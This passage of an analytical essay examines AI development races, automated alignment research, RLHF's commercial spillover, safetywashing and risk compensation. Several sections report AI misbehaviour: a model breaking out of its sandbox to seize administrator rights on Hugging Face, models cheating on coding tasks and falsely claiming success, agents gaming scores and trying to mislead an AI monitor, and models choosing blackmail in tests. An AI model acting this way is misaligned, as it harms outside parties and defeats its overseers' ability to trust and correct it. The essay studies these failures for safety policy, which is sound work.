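The contest's share of the danger depends on whether it is removed before or after the hazard externality. Removing the contest first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between a race and a common rule. If the hazard externality is removed first, the chance falls to 33%, and removing the contest then closes the remaining 39% of the gap. The contest's average share over the two orders is 65%. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A company that ignores two-thirds of the damage it does gives three times as much weight to every advantage of speed, including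 a better chance at the prize.

In Gan's contest-only case, companies take into account all the danger their own research creates for the industry, as a safety-motivated developer might, but they still want to win. Even if every developer behaved this way, the chance of catastrophe would be 33%. A developer that also took into account the harm to people outside the industry would go even slower, but Gan doesn't model this.

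The common rule that lowers the risk to 6% nearly halts capability research. If a common rule could delay the end of the takeoff period by at most 12 months, the best one would still leave a 47% chance of catastrophe. In a race, raising the share of computing power that every company devotes to safety from 5% to 25% lowers the risk from 75% to 54%, though the companies give up some of the extra safety by racing faster. Under a common rule, the same increase lowers the risk to 4.1%.

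Gan finds one other way to slow the companies to the pace a common rule would set, which is to make each publish all its capability findings immediately. No company could then get ahead, and each company's research would move everyone's frontier, so the company would bear all the danger it added. In practice, companies publish late and keep some research private, and foreign rivals read what they publish. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, provides for safety audits but lets each company choose its speed, so it doesn't slow the race in Gan's model.

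### Where the numbers come from and where they fail

These figures describe a scenario and are not estimates of the real risk. Gan took the 18 months, the 75% and the three companies from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then set the strength of the contest, without any measurement of how much AI companies care about arriving first, so that racing companies would choose to spend 50% of their computing power on capability research. The contest therefore accounts for whatever speed the other forces don't explain.

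The split also changes if AI is less dangerous. When the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, a common rule lowers it to 3.8%. The contest then accounts for 69% of the gap if Gan removes it first and 20% if Gan removes it second. The average is 44%, so the hazard externality becomes the larger cause.

The method fails when the full-speed risk is below about 11.8%. The hazard externality and ordinary impatience alone would then make companies spend more than half their computing power on capability research, so no contest of any strength fits the assumed 50%. This is a serious limit because surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites report median risks of 5% to 10%, though those surveys don't assume a full-speed takeoff. The method also fails if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months. Companies can still race when the method fails. For example, if the contest keeps its original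 strength and takeoff at ordinary racing speed takes nine months, companies put 95% of their computing power into capability research, the most the model allows.

All of this also depends on safety research making good use of the time. If it produced nothing, delay would only prolong exposure to dangerous systems, and neither racing companies nor a common rule would slow development.

### One company's restraint

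If one of Gan's three companies cuts its capability research to the 0.06% that a common rule would set, its rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That reduction is about 27% of what the same limit would achieve if it bound all three companies. If one company cuts to 10% instead, the risk falls to 68%, compared with 52% if all three do.

By the model's formula, the restrained company's chance of winning the prize falls from one in three to about 1%, so shareholders would hate the policy. But the chance of catastrophe falls by 18 percentage points, which is a very large cut, and a company that cared mainly about catastrophe should accept the trade. These numbers don't support executives' argument that stopping alone would achieve nothing, only the weaker claim that a common rule would achieve far more.

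It's also unclear whether rivals would slow down. If the prize is large compared with what a company keeps whether or not it wins, a small slowdown by one company makes the others slow down too. If the prize is smaller, they speed up. Gan's baseline is exactly on the boundary between these cases, so a small slowdown by one company has no effect on its rivals. But in the Bueno de Mesquita model, rivals do slow down when a company can credibly commit to caution, according to the Harris School of Public Policy. Whether rivals slow down or speed up therefore depends on details of the market that nobody has measured.

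### People playing a development race

All these models assume that developers calculate well. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which real people each ran an imaginary technology company in a simple race against one competitor. Of the 471 participants recruited online, 340 finished, and the analysis covers the choices of 338.

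In each round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. A winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

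At the 90% maximum, two players who always chose Safe in a nine-round race would get 59 points each, while two who always chose Unsafe would expect about 7 each. But a player whose rival stayed safe could turn a tie into a win by choosing Unsafe just once, with only a 10% risk of a setback.

People chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that participants would behave more safely at 90% than at 60%, and that their general attitude to risk would influence their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The researchers added the 10% group later.

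The researchers then looked for other patterns. The most reliable one in the main analysis was that players copied their rivals. A player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the competitor had just chosen it. In a second analysis, of the type the researchers had planned in advance, the association was weaker and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

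The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step that a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. But this result was barely significant, and it was no longer significant when the analysis left out players' first-round choices. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a safe rival, the pattern was reversed. The experiment doesn't establish that falling behind makes people reckless, though that is a reasonable hypothesis.

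The design also leaves out much of what matters in AI. Every participant had a competitor, so the experiment can't show how much recklessness competition caused. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so it can't test the hazard externality either. The copying is the most useful finding here. It suggests that one developer's haste may spread even when each developer would suffer the consequences of its own mistakes, and it might also mean that caution spreads.

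### Adding one careful developer

A founder deciding whether to enter can use Gan's model to see how the chance of catastrophe changes with the number of companies. When two companies race, they put 11% of their computing power into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe is 53%. A third company raises that chance to 75%, and a fourth raises it to 81%. The fourth adds less because by then every company is putting as much computing power into capability research as it can. If Gan's scenario were accurate, d would be 22 points for the third company and 6 for the fourth. The limit on d in the earlier invented example was 5 points, or 7 with some influence on rivals.

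Those figures assume that extra companies make everyone race harder but add no danger of their own. If each newcomer also adds its own danger, companies may do less capability research as their number grows, but total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

Polborn (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Competitively Irresponsible*, a year before co-writing the paper on fragmentation. In that model, the danger comes from having at least two competitors, and additional competitors make everyone less reckless. The most reckless competitor alone determines how much activity the race can sustain. If that is right, a careful developer can't moderate a reckless rival, but it may do little harm by joining a race that already has two competitors. The harm comes from the first challenger to a developer that would otherwise have been alone. On that view, OpenAI's challenge to Google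 in 2015 would be much harder to justify than Anthropic's founding in 2021.

The newcomers in Gan's calculations are also no more careful than anyone else. A newcomer that truly bound itself to safety would probably add less to the race, but in the example based on Armstrong and colleagues it achieved almost nothing because it hardly ever won. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues do find that a cautious public project can improve outcomes in some markets, but a government can keep paying for a project that is losing the race. A private company, which needs investors and customers, would find it harder to stay both cautious and relevant.

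These models mostly leave out the influence that founders such as Amodei count on. No developer in them invents a safety practice that rivals copy, persuades a government to regulate, or changes what engineers are willing to work on. Developers also can't change a rival's mind about the danger. Doing so could matter a great deal in Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, where restraint becomes possible only once firms believe the risk of disaster is high enough.

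Gan's figures allow a rough guess at how much influence would be enough. If safety research became 25% more productive at every company, perhaps because a careful developer published its methods, the chance of catastrophe in a three-company race would fall from 75% to 66%, even after the companies responded by racing faster. That 9-point drop would more than offset the 6 points that a fourth company adds, but not the 22 that a third adds. A 50% improvement would lower the risk only to 59%, so offsetting the third company's entry would take a larger one.

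## Whether safety research needs the most capable models

A careful developer can offset some of the risk it adds by entering the field if it improves everyone's safety research. Many founders add that only a developer near the frontier can do this, because the research needs the most capable models. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives this as a major reason for the company's existence. Some of the worst dangers may arise only in systems close to human level. Some safety methods, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a judge, work only on large models. Researchers also need to see how dangers and remedies change as models grow. And if large models turn out to be very dangerous, only work on them is likely to produce convincing evidence.

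Anthropic conceded that this creates a "difficult trade-off". Safety research that needs frontier models could speed up the arrival of dangerous ones, but too much caution would leave the most careful researchers studying systems far behind the frontier.

The argument is that safety researchers need the most capable models to observe new behaviour and to test remedies at scale. Using capable AI to do the research itself is a third need, which Anthropic mentioned only briefly in 2023 but which has since become central. These needs require different kinds of access. Anyone can rent a leading model to do research, but retraining it requires the owner's permission.

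### Observing new behaviour

The attack on Hugging Face is the best example of behaviour that small models couldn't have shown. According to 华尔街见闻's *RSI真的来了！OpenAI首席科学家：我们已造出异星心智，全人类都要刹车了*, a Chinese news article about Pachocki's essay, an unreleased OpenAI model was trying to answer a question about a table. It broke out of its test environment through a chain of unknown software flaws, gained administrator rights on Hugging Face's computers and took the answer from a live database. It followed a rule against manipulating people but ignored nearly every other restraint. Pachocki takes this as a sign that rewarding good behaviour in training works only in the kinds of situation the training covers.

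A model with 2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) can't hack a company, so nobody could have learned this from one. But the incident wasn't a planned experiment, and it harmed Hugging Face. Building a powerful model does reveal how it behaves, though this sometimes harms people who had no part in building it.

Models sold to the public show other troubling behaviour. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, cite the developers' own tests on impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. An outside researcher could run similar tests by paying for the models.

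### Testing remedies

In the future, people may have to supervise AI systems much smarter than themselves. Researchers imitate this problem by having a weak model label examples and training a stronger model on the labels, mistakes included. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used a teacher with half a billion parameters and a student with 4 billion, both openly available. The models had to judge which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. The score is the share of the performance gap recovered:

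(student trained on the teacher's labels − teacher) / (student trained on correct labels − teacher)

If the teacher gets 60% of cases right and a student trained on correct labels gets 80%, then a student that reaches 75% using the teacher's labels scores 0.75.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a score of 0.23. Nine AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days and reached 0.97, for about $18,000. The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and coding problems, though another of their good methods failed on coding.

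The team then took a method that had scored 0.78 on the small models and tried it with Claude Sonnet 4 in Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by half a point, which was within the noise. Wen and colleagues suspect they drew out the larger model's own judgements too crudely, so the method may still work. But a team without access to that training system wouldn't have found the problem.

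Tests on small models can also make good remedies look ineffective. Approaches that relied on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) mostly failed on the small models, which were too limited to benefit, but might work on stronger models.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) got better transfer, though over a smaller range. Their agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, tried to reduce ten failures in open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The failures included deception, giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs, and obeying disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours, and each attempt had about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor. A method's score on each test was the share of the gap to a perfect result that it closed. Chen and colleagues combined several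 tests with a geometric mean, so a method that failed to improve one of them scored zero overall.

The agents found methods that reduced all ten failures. The methods also worked on a test the agents never saw and on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, but they only partly fixed the failures. In comparison runs on giving in to users, the full system closed 23% to 29% of the gap. Larger teams of agents later spent a week each on open models with 32 and 72 billion parameters, and reduced all ten failures together.

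Chen and colleagues also ran an experiment that only Anthropic could have allowed. They had Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had received some initial safety training but not most of the company's usual alignment work. In about 60 hours, Sonnet tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best set, with only about 2,400 examples, raised the model's score on an automated audit of its behaviour to 65%, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. Sonnet was optimising for that same audit, so the 65% overstates how well the training worked. The two models were also almost equal on a common index of capability, at 156 and 158, so the experiment provides little evidence about supervising a much stronger successor.

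| Result | Model under study | Access the work required |
|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues: 0.97 of the gap recovered | Open models, 0.5 and 4 billion parameters | Public models and a rented AI researcher |
| Wen and colleagues: no clear gain at production scale | Claude Sonnet 4 | Anthropic's training system |
| Chen and colleagues: ten failures reduced | Open models, 2 to 72 billion parameters | Public models and a rented AI researcher |
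| Chen and colleagues: 65% on the audit, against 72% | Early version of Claude Opus 4.8 | An unreleased model and permission to retrain it |

These results support a weaker version of Anthropic's argument. Researchers can develop many remedies cheaply on small models, but someone has to test them on the most capable models before relying on them.

### Using AI as the researcher

Even the experiments on small models used a frontier model to do the research. Using AI to do safety research was also the idea behind OpenAI's Superalignment programme, which began in 2023. *Against racing to AGI* describes the plan as building an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and using it to align more powerful systems. OpenAI disbanded the team in 2024, but the idea has spread. Google DeepMind's safety plan also relies on future AI to improve human oversight, and perhaps to make some of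 it unnecessary.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says that by September the company had built an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and says that such a system could also work on alignment. Anthropic wants to automate alignment research so that safety can keep pace as AI begins to build itself.

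Early results favor the agents. Chen and colleagues asked 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety to propose remedies for seven of the ten failures, giving each of them up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after about six hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers received $150.

But the people couldn't test and revise their ideas, and the agents' winner was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck. The comparison therefore shows that agents can search through far more ideas than people can, which is valuable, but not that an agent has better ideas than an experienced researcher with the same chance to experiment.

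It is also unclear how much human direction the agents need. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, agents did no better when they started from human ideas. But Wen and colleagues found that giving each agent a different broad direction helped a lot, because agents without one tended to settle on the same few approaches. In both experiments, people had already done the harder job of deciding what to measure.

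### Checking research by an AI that nobody yet trusts

The agents in Wen and colleagues' experiment sometimes cheated. Some worked out hidden answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. On the coding problems, agents ran the programs to see which ones worked, which gave them the labels without the teacher's help. The researchers had not predicted these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others.

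Chen and colleagues detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of it was fairly harmless, such as resubmitting the same model hoping for a lucky score, but in eight cases an agent tried to mislead the AI reviewer that approved its plans. No such attempt reached the top three. However, the monitor was another copy of Claude Opus 4.8, and Chen and colleagues note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

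Bowkis and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute argue that this plan could fail even if the agents never deliberately sabotage anything. They consider a chain in which each generation of AI helps to show that the next isn't scheming, or strategically pursuing a hidden goal. At each step, somebody has to combine the results of many experiments into one judgement about whether to deploy the new model. Nobody can check that judgement directly, because doing so would mean putting a possibly dangerous AI in a position to do serious harm, which the research is supposed to avoid.

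People make mistakes in such judgements too, but an AI's mistakes may be harder to find, because training on human approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice. AI agents also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. An agent might, for instance, name a test file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested.

Errors that many studies share are especially dangerous. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new model has a 20% chance of being a schemer, and that a schemer passes any safety test half the time while an honest model always passes. If the tests are independent, passing ten of them lowers the chance that the model is a schemer to about 1 in 4,000. But if all ten rest on the same mistaken assumption, so that a schemer that passes one passes them all, the chance is still 11%. Agents with the same weights and training are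 likely to share assumptions, and they can produce hundreds of studies that appear to confirm one another.

One reply is to train agents on research tasks that people can check and hope the skill carries over to those they can't. For example, an agent might learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests and then design better ones. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty well, the agent learns to predict a bad measure. To know when a skill will carry over, researchers need a good theory of how AI systems generalise from their training. Pachocki says OpenAI has no satisfactory theory of this kind and is unlikely to develop one soon without help from stronger AI, according to 华尔街见闻. This is circular, because researchers would need the stronger AI's help to learn when they can trust it.

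Another reply is scalable oversight, which breaks a judgement into smaller questions that people can answer, perhaps with two AI systems debating each one. Bowkis and colleagues think this could help, but some of the smaller questions would still be hard, and current methods don't deal with errors that the answers share.

Researchers can also restrict agents to problems where a fixed test shows whether a remedy works, as Chen and colleagues did. People then have to trust the test rather than the agent's judgement. This seems the most reliable approach at present, but it can't find failures that nobody has thought to test for, or that are too rare to show up in testing.

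These difficulties affect capability research much less. A developer can usually measure whether a model has become better at mathematics or coding, so an automated researcher gets quick and reliable feedback. Alignment research has to rely on indirect measures, and some failures may appear only when agents work for days at a time. Automation could therefore speed up both kinds of research and still leave alignment further behind.

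### Less time at each level of capability

*Against racing to AGI* assumes for the sake of argument that better models allow better safety research. It argues that this is still not a reason to hurry, because a race leaves researchers less time with each generation of models.

To estimate the total safety progress made before a dangerous level of capability arrives, multiply researchers' yearly progress at each earlier level by the number of years before the next level arrives, then add up the results. The access argument is that researchers make more progress per year with more capable models. However, racing reduces the time they have at each level.

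Suppose safety researchers make 1 unit of progress a year with models at the first capability level, 3 at the second and 9 at the third, which is the last safe one. If they have a year at each level, they make 13 units of progress before the danger begins. If capabilities advance twice as fast, they have half a year at each level and make 6.5 units. The better models don't make up for the lost time, because a slower developer would have reached them too.

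More labour might compensate. The total would stay at 13 if a developer ran twice as many agents whenever it doubled its speed, and if agents could fully replace time. But agents can only partly replace time, because adding more of them doesn't make long experiments or careful human review much faster. Racing companies also have strong reasons to assign the extra agents to capability research. OpenAI has sometimes done the opposite, if 华尔街见闻 is right that it gave up a likely advance in mathematics to save computing power for automated alignment.

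Racing also makes much safety research less valuable. That research tests whether a model is dangerous, and the result is of little use to a developer that can't stop when the answer is yes. *Against racing to AGI* borrows a simple model from Carlsmith in which development is safe only while capability stays below the level that safety research can handle. Staying below that level requires knowing where it is and being able to hold back. A race weakens the ability to hold back, and knowing the level is less useful without that ability.

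Amodei thinks extra time would have taught researchers little in 2023 but would teach them a great deal now. This fits the argument against racing better than it may seem to. In the example, an extra year adds 1 unit of progress at the first level and 9 at the last. Someone who can slow development only once should do it late, but before the models become dangerous.

But if researchers learned so little from the models of 2023, studying them was also a poor reason to found a frontier company. In March 2023 Anthropic defended its work on large models as "vital research". It had trained the first Claude in spring 2022 and at first kept it for safety research instead of releasing it. The company could reply that it needed the early models to build the later ones, and to develop the staff and methods to study them. That defence is reasonable, but it depends much more on where the company expected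 to be in a few years than on what it could learn at the time.

Early research also seems to have been worth more than Amodei suggests. When Chen and colleagues' agents tackled the tendency to give in to users, 98% of their methods built on a technique published in 2023. Wen and colleagues adapted their whole experiment from a problem that OpenAI researchers described in 2023. More time that year could have produced more work of this kind, though it might not have solved alignment. It would also have given governments longer to prepare, and better models don't speed up the writing of laws and treaties.

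Researchers also disagree about how much time they need now. Amodei thinks the extra year or two he wants could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years, even with the AI companies' "nebulous plans" to automate safety research. Nobody has a good way to settle this, because the agents have so far succeeded on problems with clear scores, and the disagreement is mostly about problems without them.

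### Access without ownership

A frontier model has to be built before anyone can study it, but the researchers who study it don't have to work for the company that built it. Chen and colleagues' main experiments needed public models, one graphics processor per attempt and an account with an AI provider, and the team published its code. A university could do this work. It could also test any model on sale for cheating, and would contribute to frontier development only through the fees it paid.

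Testing remedies on unreleased models requires the owner's agreement, but the people involved need not all be its employees. Several of the people who worked on these experiments did so through a fellowship programme at Anthropic, and one was at the University of California, Berkeley. Amodei says that outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's have begun work at Anthropic. METR investigated the Hugging Face incident without a frontier model of its own.

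Outsiders who depend on a company's permission can lose it, and the company may show them only what it likes. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes Amodei's admission about Anthropic's published risk reports that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". A government could solve much of this problem by requiring access, though access to inspect a model wouldn't automatically include permission to retrain it or enough computing power to do so.

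A developer that owns the model can also act on what the research finds. An outside team can show that a remedy works or that a model is dangerous, but the owner decides whether to use the remedy or stop the training run. Anthropic made a version of this point in 2023, when it said that doing the research isn't enough and that an organisation must be able to put the results into real systems quickly. This is a better argument for a careful developer than the claim that research is impossible elsewhere, but it depends on the developer using its power to hold back, which neither ownership nor outside access can guarantee.

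## Safety research that adds capability or risk

Safety research can raise risk by making models more capable or easier to sell, or by making dangerous steps look safe enough to take. A capability spillover is a gain in capability or commercial value that comes out of safety work. In the break-even condition, spillovers add to d, the risk a careful developer creates by speeding up the race, so they offset some of the benefit of its safety research. The most disputed case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), an alignment technique that OpenAI used to build ChatGPT.

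### How RLHF works

A newly built language model has only learned to predict the next word of text from the internet, not to do what a user asks. Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, and colleagues published reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in 2017, applying it at first to simulated robots and Atari games. Christiano expected people to supervise AI by judging what it did, and wanted to show that this was practical before tackling cases where people can't judge well. Amodei, who managed him, persuaded him to collect judgements from real people from the start instead of simulating them.

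Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to GPT-3, OpenAI's language model. They hired 40 contractors and produced a model called InstructGPT in three steps:

1. Contractors wrote good answers to a sample of prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts.
2. Contractors ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt, for about 33,000 prompts. OpenAI trained a second model, the reward model, to predict these rankings. It gives every answer a score, and the difference between two scores determines how likely people are to prefer one answer to the other. A lead of 2 points, for example, means a predicted 88% chance.
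3. The language model answered about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted the language model to earn higher scores.

People don't have to read the answers in the last step, so a modest number of human judgements can shape many answers. But the model also learns to give the answers its raters prefer, even when the raters are mistaken. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their model learned the preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and researchers.

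Raters preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, raters preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included a few examples. The small model almost certainly had less knowledge than the large one, but RLHF trained it to use its knowledge in the way customers wanted. A model a hundred times smaller is also much cheaper to run.

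The training that made InstructGPT much more useful also made it safer in some ways. It gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. When it should have relied only on a supplied text, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It also produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs when asked to be respectful, though it was no less biased. The training made it worse at some standard tests, an effect that Ouyang and colleagues call an "alignment tax", but they removed most of the loss by mixing in some of GPT-3's original training.

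### ChatGPT and the money that followed

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a free chatbot trained with RLHF, in November 2022. Sterri and Skjelbred write in *Automation and Its Discontents* that RLHF and similar techniques were arguably crucial to the commercial success of AI because they made it reliably useful.

Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, defended his RLHF work against the charge that such research adds capability or risk. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, replied that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He thought ChatGPT had set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft, with an effect equal to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, and that RLHF was mostly responsible. The same discussion includes a Reuters report that the bank UBS estimated ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users in January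 2023, two months after launch. UBS's analysts couldn't recall a consumer internet application growing faster.

Christiano thought the chat format and easy access mattered more than RLHF. He thought people hadn't noticed how good language models had become, and that they would soon have learned this from some other product, probably GPT-4 at the latest. He also believed that training on good example conversations would have worked about as well as RLHF.

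The evidence on this last point was poor. OpenAI had released two versions of GPT-3.5, one trained on highly rated answers and a later one trained with RLHF. Christiano saw only modest differences between them, though OpenAI may have changed other things too. Habryka pointed to Sydney, the chatbot that Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in early 2023, whose behaviour was so bad that he considered it "economically unviable". Another forum user guessed that Microsoft had trained Sydney without RLHF. If so, RLHF may have been what made a chatbot good enough for a large company to sell. But users had also manipulated Sydney through the web pages it searched.

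The two men ended up closer than they began. Habryka guessed that total investment in AI in 2023, very broadly defined, was $200 billion to $500 billion, and Christiano accepted that ChatGPT might have added $10 billion to a total that large. Christiano estimated that releasing ChatGPT had brought AGI forward by one to four weeks. Habryka estimated eight to sixteen weeks, partly because he expected the new money to go more directly into building AGI. If each lost year of safety research adds 4 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe, as in the invented example earlier, one week adds about 0.08 points and sixteen weeks add about 1.2. Habryka also worried that ChatGPT would draw more companies into the race, including large ones he thought less careful than the existing leaders. If the race models are even roughly right, the added competition could matter much more than a few weeks'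 acceleration.

Christiano guessed that all his work at OpenAI had brought powerful AI forward by only days, and he thought the benefits outweighed this. He argued that researchers can't study how a basic method fails until it works, and that more ambitious methods, such as debate between AI systems, use many of the same components. He also argued that if models had stayed hard to use, people would have underestimated them for longer and then reacted more abruptly.

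Christiano was judging his own work. If other researchers would soon have developed RLHF anyway, as part of his defence holds, then his early start did less harm but also less good. He replied that doing something sooner, or differently, still matters. He also conceded that a better argument against people like him was that safety-motivated researchers had helped to train language models in the first place. That objection applies to the whole strategy of safety-motivated development, so it would remain even if RLHF itself did little harm.

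### When a safety score measures capability

If safety and capability are hard to separate, a developer may report progress on safety when it has only built a more capable model. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) defines its title term as presenting capability gains as safety gains, and tests how easily this could happen.

They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, including tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of these scores that varied most from model to model. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, so they used it as each model's capability score. They ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means identical rankings, 0 means no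 relationship, and a negative figure means that more capable models tended to be less safe.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Correct answers about long texts, a task used in research on supervising AI | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday morality | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Good replies in conversation | 0.79 |
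| Discrim-Eval | Treating social groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts designed to defeat safety training | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text-based games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP | Lacking knowledge useful for building weapons or hacking | −0.81 to −0.88 |

Around half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another.

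The choice of measure could also decide the result. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while root-mean-square calibration error had a correlation of only 0.20. The Brier score is not a pure measure of calibration because it also rewards accuracy. If one model answers yes-or-no questions with 50% confidence and is right half the time, and another answers with 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time, both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0.25 and 0.09 (lower is better).

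These correlations show that more capable models score better on many safety tests, not that safety research makes models more capable. A company can therefore improve its scores just by building a bigger model. Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing models of the same size, as Ouyang and colleagues did with InstructGPT. Ren and colleagues doubt that developers will keep to such norms. They note that Google DeepMind reported one part of BBQ, a bias test, as a safety result, although the test's creators had included that part only as an ordinary question-answering comparison.

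These figures describe models from 2024 and earlier, and later findings are more mixed. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that safety benchmarks with the same stated subject often ranked the models quite differently. They also confirmed the problem with the bias benchmark BBQ, on which models' accuracy tracked their results on reasoning tests more closely than their results on other bias tests. BBQ is still often the only bias result that companies report for a new commercial model.

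*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examines tests of AI agents, including R-Judge, in which a model judges whether a record of an agent's actions is unsafe. A model that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.69 on R-Judge's main measure, higher than five of the 21 real models. Scores on that measure had a correlation of 0.76 with general knowledge, but the share of harmless records that models correctly recognised had a correlation of only 0.16. The second correlation had been 0.85 when the researchers had tested only nine models, so small samples can be badly misleading. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) reports a similar weakness in safety tests of ordinary chatbots, where a model can raise its overall safety score by refusing more requests indiscriminately.

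Greater capability doesn't reliably make models behave better, either. *PropensityBench* (2025) reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and capability. Its measure of capability is a ranking based on users' votes, the same kind of ranking that Ren and colleagues had treated as a test of alignment. Wang and colleagues found that models with more knowledge were somewhat more likely to choose blackmail or leaking in fictional scenarios. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) mentions several other benchmarks with preliminary evidence in the same direction.

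### Differential progress

Ren and colleagues wanted safety researchers to aim for differential progress, or work that improves safety more than it improves capability. They advised researchers to leave problems that bigger models will solve anyway and work on those that will persist or get worse. They also advised them to publish how strongly each new safety benchmark correlates with capability.

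Suppose safety researchers need 60 months to prepare for a dangerous system that will arrive in 48, leaving them 12 months short. A project that saves them 6 months of work and brings the system forward by 1 month reduces the shortfall to 7 months. Another project that also saves 6 months but brings the system forward by 9 increases the shortfall to 15 months, even though it is genuine and successful safety research.

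If the policy banned all spillovers, it would exclude most research on getting AI to follow instructions, because customers pay for that too. But the definition allows a large spillover if the safety gain is larger. By this test, RLHF was worth developing if it saved alignment researchers more time than it took from them. Christiano thinks it did, but his critics disagree. Benchmark correlations can't settle this, because they don't measure how much sooner anything will happen.

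### Taking more risks because each one is smaller

Safety work can raise risk even if it adds nothing to capability, because it can lead developers to take more risks. Suppose a developer takes ten risky steps, such as releasing stronger models or giving agents access to more computer systems, and each has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is about 18%. If a new technique halves the danger of each step, that chance falls to about 10% if the developer still takes ten steps, but it returns to about 18% with 20 steps and rises to about 26% with 30.

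Risk compensation occurs when people respond to better protection by taking more risk. It differs from moral hazard, in which people take more risks because somebody else will bear the consequences, but the two can occur together. A mountaineer who buys a better rope and then tries a harder route may be making a sensible trade. An AI developer that responds to better safety methods by building more capable systems also exposes people who gain little from the added capability and never agreed to it.

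Safety testing can involve the same temptation, because developers who trust a barrier too much can end up running tests they would otherwise consider reckless. Developers ask models to attack computer systems to learn how dangerous the models are, and rely on a closed test environment to keep the attacks away from real targets. In 2026, models from several developers broke into real outside systems during such tests.

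### When safer technology makes a race more dangerous

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft from the research organisation GovAI, models risk compensation between two states racing to use a technology such as AI weapons. Each state's technical knowledge grows by chance over time. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or, if it knows enough, deploy a weaker version that it understands better. A state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can deploy without danger. A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1, and losing the race lowers a state's payoff by e, which again stands for enmity and is always less than 1.

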